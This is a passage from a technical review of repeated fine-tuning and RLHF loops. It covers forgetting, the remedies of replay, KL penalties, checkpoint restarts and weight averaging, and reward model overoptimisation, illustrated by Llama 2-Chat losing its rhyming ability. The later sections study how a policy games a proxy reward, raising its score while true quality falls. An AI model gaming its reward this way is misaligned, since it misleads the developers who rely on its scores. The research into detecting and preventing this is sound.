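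The damage came from repeating the same solutions. A third version of the model was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. After a full pass through the everyday instructions, it still solved 95.0% of the test problems, compared with 86.0% for the version trained on repeated solutions.

This suggests a risk in training each round on the winners from all rounds so far. If each round continues from the last round's weights, the model has trained on the first round's winners five times by the end of the fifth round, or ten times with two epochs per round. In Sheikh's main 9-billion-parameter run, about three passes did no harm, but about eight did. Repetitions may be less harmful when they are spread over several rounds and mixed with new answers than when they occur within one stage. Developers can avoid this repetition by starting each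 round from an older checkpoint or by sampling new answers to the old prompts.

### Replaying answers that nobody has selected

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters to learn new facts, using 9,600 questions and answers about either energy engineering or biomedicine. The models learned many of the facts but lost an average of 28.1 points on five general benchmarks.

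Much of that loss came from the models writing short answers to everything after training on new answers that averaged about 30 tokens. On an instruction-following test, the typical answer shrank from 190 words to 20. When a prompt asked for a letter entirely in lower case, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed.

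To prevent the loss, Shi and colleagues had the original model answer 9,600 general prompts once, before any new training. During training, half the examples in each update were new facts and half were these saved answers. The training objective was

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Here L_new is the usual fine-tuning loss on the new facts. The second term compares the next-token probabilities of the original model, p_0, with those of the model in training, p_θ, averaged over the positions in the saved answers. The weight λ was 0.25. This loss combines replay with distillation from an earlier version of the model.

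The average loss fell to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts as well as before. Shi and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Material used to preserve earlier behaviour | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers, matching the original model's probabilities | 20.6 |
| Unprompted text from the original model, matching its probabilities | 9.2 |
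| General prompts with answers from a public dataset, as ordinary training text | 7.5 |
| General prompts with the original model's answers, as ordinary training text | 3.1 |
| General prompts with the original model's answers, matching its probabilities | 2.4 |

Matching the original model's probabilities adds little once the prompts and answers are well chosen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers, which is much closer to what Meta did, reduced the loss to 3.1 points. The choice of prompts matters far more, because a distillation penalty acts directly only on the text it is applied to.

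The author of the answers matters too. With the same prompts and the same training loss, answers from the dataset left more than twice as much forgetting as the model's own answers. The reason is easiest to see for a single word. Suppose the original model continues a line with "sea" 70% of the time and "sky" 30% of the time, and the current model still has the same probabilities. Each saved answer containing "sea" pushes the score of that word up by 1 − 0.7, and each answer containing "sky" pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is

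$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

so replay leaves the model alone unless the new training has changed it. If another writer uses "sea" only 40% of the time, the average push is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7, or −0.30. Training on that writer's text changes the model even when it has forgotten nothing.

Earlier winners fall between these two cases. An earlier version of the model wrote them, but selection changed how often each answer appears. If the model gives "sea" a probability of 70% and it appears in 80% of the winners, the average push towards "sea" is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7, or +0.10. Training on old winners therefore moves the policy towards the answers that an earlier reward model favoured, while training on unselected answers moves it back towards the earlier policy. Unselected answers should work better for preserving an ability that the reward model undervalues.

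Shi and colleagues used replay prompts that covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, which overlap with the benchmarks. They did not test abilities that the replay prompts left out. Developers would probably need to include requests for verse in the replay prompts to preserve a model's ability to rhyme.

### Replaying the original training data, or a substitute

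Developers who start from another company's model often cannot replay its pretraining data, because most companies do not publish it. Riemer and colleagues tested whether similar text could replace it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They used LoRA rather than changing all the weights.

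Without replay, this short training lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 9.3 points for the smallest model and 20.9 for the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model ended slightly below where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had started.

Riemer and colleagues then added one passage of web text, up to 512 tokens long, for every training example. The average loss over all model sizes fell from 15.4 to 5.4 points, and the models improved on the new task almost as much as before. Three passages per example reduced the loss to 4.6 points, but seven were no better, at 4.9.

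One passage per example amounts to only about half a million tokens of web text, yet it removed two-thirds of the loss. Lin and colleagues had replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens of real pretraining data and still found losses, which they attributed to poor coverage of what the model knew. Poor coverage can't be the full explanation if so much less text worked in another experiment. Possibly, short training on one task mostly disturbs general habits, which almost any varied text exercises, while ten rounds of preference training may also damage particular abilities that a random sample rarely covers. This is a guess, because the two groups used different models and tests.

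*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used text generated by the model itself instead of stored data. The researchers prompted an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters with only the marker that starts a document, and it produced passages resembling web articles, stories and code. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the generated text prevented almost all the forgetting they measured. The same penalty worked equally well on web text from another developer's training data.

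Ordinary fine-tuning on the web text instead caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model learn a new distribution of text, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions from changing. Riemer and colleagues, however, found that ordinary training on web text helped, and that text generated by the model had too little variety to make much difference. Replay text can therefore help or harm depending on the training loss, the model and how closely the text resembles what the model already produces.

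The choice of tests may also make replaying unprompted text look better than it is. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which can miss damage to longer answers such as poems. When Shi and colleagues replayed unprompted text, the score on MMLU, also a multiple-choice test, fell by only 0.8 points, but instruction following fell by 14.2 points and code writing by 15.9.

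Marek and colleagues also ran a small experiment that resembles repeated rounds. A model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost its earlier abilities each time it learned a new task. In another run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate training examples of the old tasks. The model then kept all four abilities. They stored no old data, so the examples of addition came from successive versions of the model. All four tasks have exact answers, though, and small errors might accumulate more easily in tasks that don't, such as writing poetry.

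Replay is limited when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two 6-million-parameter models on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With a KL penalty, the model pretrained on fewer tokens improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the model pretrained on more could improve at either language only by getting worse at the other. The largest Llama 2 model was pretrained on about 29 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 in the first case. If results from such small models apply to larger ones, lack of capacity is unlikely to explain Llama 2's trouble with rhyme.

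### Practising old tasks with fresh answers

A team can also keep only the old prompts and have the current model answer them again. ReMind, a review method by Qin and colleagues, does this with problems the model has already mastered. Phan and colleagues apply the idea more broadly in their method, RECAP.

They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model only on reasoning problems, using GRPO. Its average over nine benchmarks rose from 46.4 to 52.9, but, as with V3, it got worse at something specific. Its score on LISA, which tests whether it can mark out objects in images, fell from 65.1 to 57.6.

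Phan and colleagues then mixed in two older kinds of task. For locating objects, the model produced new answers and received a verifiable reward based on how well they overlapped with the correct region. For reading text in images, it trained on supplied answers. Sampling evenly from all the sources restored the LISA score to 65.2, but the model lost some of its gain in reasoning. Its score on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, was 36.1 with replay and 40.7 without it.

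RECAP tries to avoid this cost by changing the weight of each training objective during the run. It uses two measurements for each objective:

- c is the average loss in the previous stretch of training divided by the average in the current one, so a value above 1 means that the model is still improving.
- i measures how much the loss fluctuates relative to its size.

The weight is proportional to

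$$e^{(c+i)/5}$$

Objectives the model has already learned, such as formatting answers correctly, get less weight than those that are still improving or unstable. With these weights, the model scored 67.2 on LISA and 40.8 on MathVerse, so it kept both the old ability and the gain in reasoning.

The formula doesn't easily explain an improvement this large. Later in training, c is close to 1 for many objectives, while i is about 0.3 for the least stable objective and nearly zero for the most stable. The least stable objective then gets only about 6% more weight than the most stable (a factor of e^0.06). Larger differences early in the run, or variation between runs, may account for some of the 4.8-point gain on MathVerse. The evidence that replay restored the LISA score is simpler, because sampling without any reweighting was enough to restore it.

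Fresh answers have two advantages over stored winners. The model doesn't repeatedly train on identical text, and its answers can improve as it learns. But a model that has mostly lost an ability rarely produces good examples of it. If 40% of the model's poems rhyme well, ten samples have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% rhyme well, the chance falls to 9.6%, and the reward model still has to score that poem highest. A stored poem from V1 remains available however badly V3 rhymes. Replaying old prompts with fresh answers is therefore better suited to preventing a loss than to repairing one.

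### Starting again from an older checkpoint

Restarting each round from the base model can keep earlier abilities without storing earlier answers. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used their version of this loop, ReST-EM, to train Google's PaLM 2 models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers could be checked automatically.

In each round, Singh and colleagues use the latest model to generate 32 solutions to every mathematics problem or 64 to every programming problem. They keep up to ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. They then fine-tune the original pretrained model, rather than the latest one, using only the solutions from that round.

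For programming, they compared restarting from the base model each round with continuing from the previous round's model. The two approaches scored similarly on APPS, the set of programming problems used in training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. They ran this comparison on only one of the PaLM 2 models and reported the results in a graph without exact values.

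The fine-tuned models also showed no major decline on any of 23 varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. After fine-tuning, the larger model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k tested. So repeated training does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, at least over a few rounds with exact checks. Restarting and the limit of ten solutions per problem may both have helped.

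More rounds did not always improve performance, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger PaLM 2 model's score rose from 41.0% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions from the original model reached 40.3%. Better samples from later models therefore helped more than a larger training set alone, by at most 1.6 points.

On APPS, scores fell in the second round even as accuracy on the training problems kept rising. HumanEval scores also fell with more rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH. Resetting the weights each round removed earlier changes to them, but any overfitting from the first round probably still reached the second through the solutions that the first-round model wrote.

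It can also matter whether training starts from the base model or the first fine-tuned model. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to write emails, abstracts, reviews and posts in the style of particular users. A larger Gemma model scored the answers by comparing them with what the users had written. After one round, a model that started from the fine-tuned checkpoint reached 96% of the average score of one that started from the base model.

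Salemi and colleagues believe that the base model could learn more freely because earlier training had not fixed its behavior. Their comparison covers only the tasks used in training, so it does not measure how well the model keeps earlier abilities. The same larger model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the difference may reflect that model's biases. Still, the result suggests that restarting from the base model need not worsen performance on the new task.

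A restart discards what later rounds taught, so developers who restart have more reason to keep the highest-scoring answers from earlier rounds. For example, if Llama 2-Chat had learned to rhyme on request during V1's training, its highest-scoring answers from that round would be the only record of that skill after a restart.

### Penalties, weight averaging and newer samples

A KL penalty can keep a model close to its starting policy without any old prompts or answers. Riemer and colleagues tested this in the same experiments as web text, calculating the penalty only on prompts from the new task. The next table shows their results, averaged over four model sizes. Gains on the new task are increases in how closely the model's answers matched the supplied ones.

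| Remedy | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Web text and weak KL penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Medium KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The strong penalty prevents forgetting mainly by keeping the model from learning the new task. Combining web text with the weak penalty keeps the full gain on the new task and removes about four-fifths of the loss of earlier abilities. The medium penalty preserves more of those abilities but reduces the gain by about a quarter.

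A penalty on the new task's own text worked much less well for Shi and colleagues, who still found a loss of 20.6 points. The models had to learn new facts, and the penalty resisted the same changes that the training was meant to produce. Replay can preserve behaviour on old prompts while leaving the model free to change its answers to new ones. Phan and colleagues also found no benefit on LISA from adding a KL penalty to their evenly mixed data, and the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, fell from 31.9 to 29.6.

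Weight averaging also needs no old data. In the ten-round experiment by Lin and colleagues, it beat pretraining replay on common-sense questions and translation but not on reading comprehension. WARP, a 2024 method, averages weights in every round of reinforcement learning and starts the next round from the averaged model.

A simplified calculation shows how averaging can limit drift over many rounds. Suppose each round of training changes the weights by the same amount, δ, and developers then average the result equally with the base model. The distance from the base model after successive rounds is

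$$0.5\,\delta,\quad 0.75\,\delta,\quad 0.875\,\delta,\;\dots$$

and it never exceeds δ. Without averaging, it would reach 10δ after ten rounds. Training on every round's winners slows the change in the policy but doesn't impose a limit of this kind. A limit on the weights does not guarantee that a particular ability survives, however, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance between weights predicted forgetting poorly. Averaging with the base model also removes part of what the new training taught.

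Training on samples from the current policy reduced forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Unlike replay, this method limits the damage done by the new training itself. It was not enough to prevent forgetting under the strong selection in Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues linked the benefit of samples from the current model to a smaller KL divergence from the base model on the new task. Sheikh's results make KL divergence harder to use as a warning. The version trained on repeated solutions had moved 0.111 nats per token from the base model and was easily harmed by later training. Sheikh then trained another version on solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.5, using each about once. It moved three-quarters as far, but later training did it no noticeable harm.

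The two experiments measure different kinds of loss. Shenfeld and colleagues tracked older abilities while a model learned a new task, and Sheikh tested whether the most recently trained ability survived the next stage. In a repeated loop, both kinds of loss can affect the same skill, because V2's newest ability becomes one of V3's older ones. A developer who monitors only the divergence could miss the effect of repeated text or wrongly reject a model that is safe to train further.

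### What developers report

Developers tend to combine these methods. For R1, DeepSeek both restarted from its base model and reused some of an earlier model's training data. Meta's Llama 3 team drew some of its samples from whichever checkpoint was best at a particular capability.

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, gives a more detailed account of replay. Jupiter-N is a version of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, which the British company Locai Labs adapted for computer tasks, Welsh and knowledge of British culture. Nvidia publishes the training data for Nemotron, so Drayson could replay real examples as well as text generated by the model. He used three sources:

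- 8,200 new answers from the unmodified Nemotron to chat and instruction-following prompts
- 2,060 of its longer reasoning answers
- 15,000 conversations from its original fine-tuning data

Together they make up about 22% of the roughly 116,000 training examples. Drayson chose the mixture after trials on a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
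| Completing tasks on a computer's command line | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Welsh science questions | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Following instructions, without a reasoning step | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 |

The last two rows show no loss on abilities that the new training might have damaged, even though most of the replayed examples involved following instructions or holding a conversation. The Welsh result comes from only 50 questions, so the increase is nine more correct answers.

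These scores can't show how much replay contributed, because the table does not include a 120-billion-parameter model trained without replay. Drayson also used LoRA, a low learning rate and a single pass through the data, all of which may have limited forgetting. Locai Labs has published the nine training datasets separately, so another team could retrain the model without the three replay sources and measure the difference.

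## Was this overfitting to the reward model?

A policy overfits to a learned reward model, which researchers call reward overoptimisation, when training raises the policy's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. This could have affected V3's rhymes in two ways. Selecting for high scores may have gone so far that answers got worse overall, or answers may have kept improving on average while the reward model undervalued rhyme.

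### Where the score and the quality part

Measuring overoptimisation requires a trusted score at every stage of training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

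Both scores rose at first. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. When the team simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in gold score over the original policy followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here a is the initial gain per unit of d, and b determines how quickly that gain falls as d increases. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

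The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats), with a gain of 1.25. Picking the best of about 1,400 answers would reach that point. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5.

The curve also applies to the idealised loop with a fixed reward model, because t rounds of best-of-10 select exactly as strongly as one round of best-of-10^t.

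| Rounds of best-of-10 | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 3.24 | 1.14 |

The first round brings almost three-quarters of the possible gain, and the fourth already does slight harm.

With PPO, the gold score followed a different curve, d(a − b ln d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). PPO also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using the divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping PPO earlier. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

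Gao and colleagues link a and b to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, each extra point of proxy score then brings

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true score. If the noise has half the variance of the true score, that is two-thirds of a point. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient, which lowers a, but it never makes the true score fall.

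The fall, which b describes, probably comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their scores remained useful under stronger selection.

### More comparisons allow more selection

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

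Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it. In their mathematical model, true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and any given prompt makes a share p of all possible answers relevant. Whatever the training method, the average gain over the original policy is then at most

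$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where D is the KL divergence from the original policy. Once D exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain information about only 2M answers at most.

In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the team found the number of samples, up to 8,192, at which picking the proxy's top-scoring sample gave the highest gold score. That peak grew roughly with the square root of ln M, which fitted significantly better than ln M alone for the larger proxies but only slightly better for the smallest.

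Either way, extra data brings slow returns. The square root of ln M increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

A loop might overoptimise one kind of answer and not others because p varies between kinds of prompt. Suppose a reward model is trained on a million comparisons, and p is 10% for a typical prompt but 0.01% for a request for rhyming verse. The limit is 12.2 nats for the typical prompt and 5.3 nats for verse. Three rounds of best-of-10 reach 5.9 nats, which is over the limit for verse but well under the limit for the typical prompt. The example exaggerates the difference, since a real reward model can apply some of what it learned from prose to poems.

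Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same curve as the gold score under PPO. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

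Rejection-sampling fine-tuning may be especially sensitive to errors in the score. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports that RAFT was less robust to noisy rewards than RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. The four answers about ice from the first section, scored 0.9, 1.7, 0.4 and −0.6, illustrate a possible reason. RLOO would weight them by +0.4, +1.5, −0.3 and −1.6. If an error lowered the best answer's score from 1.7 to 0.8, best-of-4 would discard that answer and train only on the one that scored 0.9. RLOO would still make the best answer more probable, with a weight of +0.6.

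### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Meta retrained its reward models as new comparisons arrived, which should limit overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and that each new reward model starts the curve again with the same a and b. Every round then adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

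$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

Retraining therefore adds bd ln k to the gold score. This offsets the loss from errors on unfamiliar answers, which b represents, but not the loss from random noise, which is part of a. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced annotators. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The team trained a new proxy on these choices, then trained the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They measured the results on 2,000 other instructions and repeated most configurations with eight random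 seeds.

They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The latest round's, a sample from every round, or all of them | All rounds' comparisons did best |
| Reward models | The latest one, the mean or minimum of all their scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference with the smaller proxies |
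| Starting checkpoint for the policy | The supervised model, the previous round's policy, or a mixture of weights | The supervised model was the most robust |

After one round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the supervised model. After four rounds, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at that distance, whichever comparisons the team had used. With the larger proxies, taking the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores gave nearly the same result as training on all the comparisons.

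These distances do not indicate when a rejection-sampling loop would fail, because PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same change in score.

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training. Starting from a mixture of older and newer weights gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't rescue runs that had strongly overoptimised.

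Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method, and most methods improved little after the third. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together from round to round. But when the policy moved far from its starting point, the distributions of the two scores still diverged, so the averages alone made the reward model look more reliable than it was.

Using all the comparisons helped mainly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, it gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as the latest round alone. When the team sampled from every round but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than using only the latest comparisons. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. One round here supplied only about 1,000, so extra data may have mattered more than usual.

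Wolf and colleagues replayed old comparisons to train the reward model, whereas Meta replayed old answers to train the policy. Replaying comparisons can correct the score used to select new poems, while replaying answers does not change that score and adds back poems that earlier reward models selected. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that Meta's remedy works.

Meta may already have been using all its comparisons. It tested how its reward models improved as weekly batches accumulated, which suggests that it kept the older batches. If so, using all the comparisons, the option that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, did not prevent V3's loss.

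Retraining can also reinforce an error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward model learns from the current policy's answers. Each answer then receives a score and also influences the next reward model, but standard training accounts only for the score. The policy can therefore move towards bad answers that score well, and feedback on those answers can strengthen the mistake.

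In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found this most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They prevented it by adding a penalty based on each answer's influence on the next reward model, and tested the penalty on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They analyzed reward models trained only on current answers, so their results don't contradict the improvement that Wolf and colleagues found when they kept older comparisons.

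A related problem could affect poetry. If a policy rarely writes rhyming poems, annotators rarely compare a rhyming poem with an unrhymed one, so new comparisons can do little to teach the reward model to value rhyme more.

### When a wrong score still improves the answers

Selection by a faulty score can still raise true quality. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied this in the loop of user choices that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. In their version, a share φ of users choose by a wrong score, and the rest choose by the true one.

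Let u be the exponential of an answer's true score and v the exponential of its wrong score. When users choose from a very large number of answers, the formula that Wei and Zhang derive for the next policy implies that the average of u changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathbb{E}[u]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\mathbb{E}[v]}$$

The first term can't be negative, so if the covariance is positive, true quality rises no matter how many users apply the wrong score. If the covariance is negative, the outcome depends on which term is larger in magnitude. Setting φ to 1 describes a loop in which every choice is based on a faulty reward model, so the sign of the covariance alone determines whether quality rises or falls.

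This is the earlier covariance rule applied to true quality. The rule applies separately to each trait, so training on one faulty score can improve poems overall while making rhyme rarer. In an invented example, a policy writes four kinds of poem equally often. The numbers are values of u and v.

| Poem | True value | Value according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and rhymed | 4 | 3 |
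| Fluent and unrhymed | 3 | 4 |
| Awkward and rhymed | 2 | 1 |
| Awkward and unrhymed | 1 | 2 |

The reward model correctly ranks fluent poems above awkward ones but wrongly ranks unrhymed poems above rhymed ones. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of poem by its score from the reward model, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds | Average value according to the reward model | Average true value | Share of poems that rhyme |
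|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 3.10 | 28% |
| 5 | 3.76 | 3.14 | 19% |
| 10 | 3.94 | 3.05 | 5% |

The average true value rises for five rounds because fluency counts for more than rhyme in this example. It then falls, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. But rhyme declines from the first round. A team that checked only average quality after three rounds would see steady progress, even though the share of rhyming poems had dropped by almost half.

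Wei and Zhang tested their theory with an image generator and an invented preference ranking of ten image classes. They reversed 20% of the preference labels used to train the reward model. When they chose the labels whose reversal would do the most damage, the average reward fell round after round, and the generator ended up producing mostly the least preferred classes. When they chose labels at random, the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs.

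The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the harm they cause. Meta's helpfulness reward model disagreed with annotators on more than a third of held-out comparisons, but that figure doesn't show whether its errors disfavored rhyme. In one set of runs, Aouad and colleagues randomly changed about a third of the labels, and the gold score still improved with more comparisons, much as it did without the noise.

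Wei and Zhang also mixed real pictures into the training data, which kept the output closer to those pictures but did not move it back towards the preferred classes. Unselected old poems could likewise keep a policy close to its earlier behaviour, but they wouldn't correct the reward model.

### How well the diagnosis fits Llama 2-Chat

A general decline in quality is unlikely. Meta reported that the versions kept improving and that it had seen no divergence between the reward and human preferences. Those checks relied largely on average scores, so they could have missed a fault that affected only verse.

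Such a fault would explain the reported pattern well. It would also be consistent with some recovery once Meta added winners from earlier rounds.

Meta's published accuracy figures are consistent with a reward model strongly biased against rhyme. Suppose annotators compare rhyming poems with unrhymed ones and prefer each kind half the time, and the reward model agrees with them 75% of the time when they prefer the unrhymed poem but only 50% of the time when they prefer the rhyming one. Its overall accuracy would be 62.5%, close to the 63.2% that Meta measured across all its helpfulness comparisons.

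In those contests, the unrhymed poem wins 62.5% of the time, although people like both kinds equally. In the earlier example, a 60% win rate was enough to reduce the share of rhyming poems by a third in three rounds.

The early reward models would have been the most likely to have such a fault, because they were trained on the least data. The first three of Meta's 14 batches contained about 52,000 comparisons, fewer than the 90,000 that Gao and colleagues used, although Meta also had open-source comparisons. Meta has not published which batches it used for each version.

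The error could also lie with the annotators. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. An annotator comparing two poems quickly may choose the one that reads more smoothly without checking whether the lines rhyme. If a reward model learned this habit, its scores would match the annotators' choices and still select against rhyme. Comparing those scores with human ratings would not reveal the problem if the raters had the same habit.

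Random quirks of one reward model would often have disappeared when Meta trained the next. A preference for smooth phrasing could persist more easily, because it would come from the comparisons used to train the reward models.

However, a loss like V3's can occur without a faulty reward model. Wu and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both found that models got worse at some tasks after training with verifiable rewards. Those losses must have had another cause, such as forgetting or low-temperature sampling, which could also have affected Llama 2-Chat.

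Overfitting to the reward model is therefore a plausible explanation for V3's weaker rhyming, but the published evidence does not clearly favour it over forgetting or a change in the prompts. The loss of one skill while average quality improves is not enough to identify the cause.

### What each cause predicts

Examining the reward model, the highest-scoring answers and retrained versions of the policy could help distinguish the possible causes. In the next table, "narrowing" means that variety decreases without any bias against rhyme.

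| Test | Forgetting | Narrowing | Reward model undervalues rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on rhymed against unrhymed pairs | The same whichever poem people prefer | The same whichever poem people prefer | Lower when people prefer the rhyming poem |
| Rhyming share among winners, compared with all samples | About equal | About equal, but rare forms may be missing | Lower among winners |
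| Restarting from an older checkpoint with the same winners | Most of the ability returns | Missing forms return only if the older checkpoint still writes them | Rhyme stays low to the extent that the policy imitates the winners |
| Rescoring old samples with a more accurate reward model | Little change in the rhyming share | Little change in the rhyming share | More rhyming poems win |
| Replaying old winners with the reward model held fixed | The ability returns and lasts | Forms present in the old winners return | Rhyme partly recovers, then declines again |

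The accuracy test has to report separate figures for pairs in which people prefer the rhyming poem and pairs in which they prefer the unrhymed one. A single overall figure would hide the bias in the example above, where the two accuracies are 50% and 75%. With 400 pairs of each kind, the difference between the two accuracies would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 25-point gap would be obvious.

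A low share of rhyming poems among the winners shows that selection worked against rhyme, but the reward model may still be right, since readers may prefer unrhymed verse. Prompts that ask for rhymes give a clearer result, particularly if the test counts correct rhymes as well as poems that attempt them. If the reward model usually gives higher scores to poems with fewer correct rhymes on those prompts, it is probably faulty, unless the poems with more correct rhymes are worse in other ways.

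Restarting training from an older checkpoint separates damage to the weights from problems in the training data. Suppose V3 began from V2's weights. If the older checkpoint rhymed well after training on the same winning answers, those answers could not have been the main problem. If V3 had already started from that checkpoint, the test would only repeat the original training.

If the team kept the rejected answers as well as the selected ones, rescoring old samples can test whether the earlier reward models selected well. If a later, more accurate reward model selected many more rhyming poems from the same V1 and V2 samples, the earlier models had probably scored those poems too low. A later model with the same bias would show no difference, so the team would first need to check that model's accuracy on verse.

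Replay can help distinguish forgetting from overfitting only if the reward model stays the same, because a better reward model could restore rhyme without any old answers. In the earlier example with a constant bias, replay brought only a partial and brief recovery, so a full and lasting recovery with a fixed reward model would suggest forgetting. Meta's reward models also changed, so its account does not show whether overfitting caused the loss.

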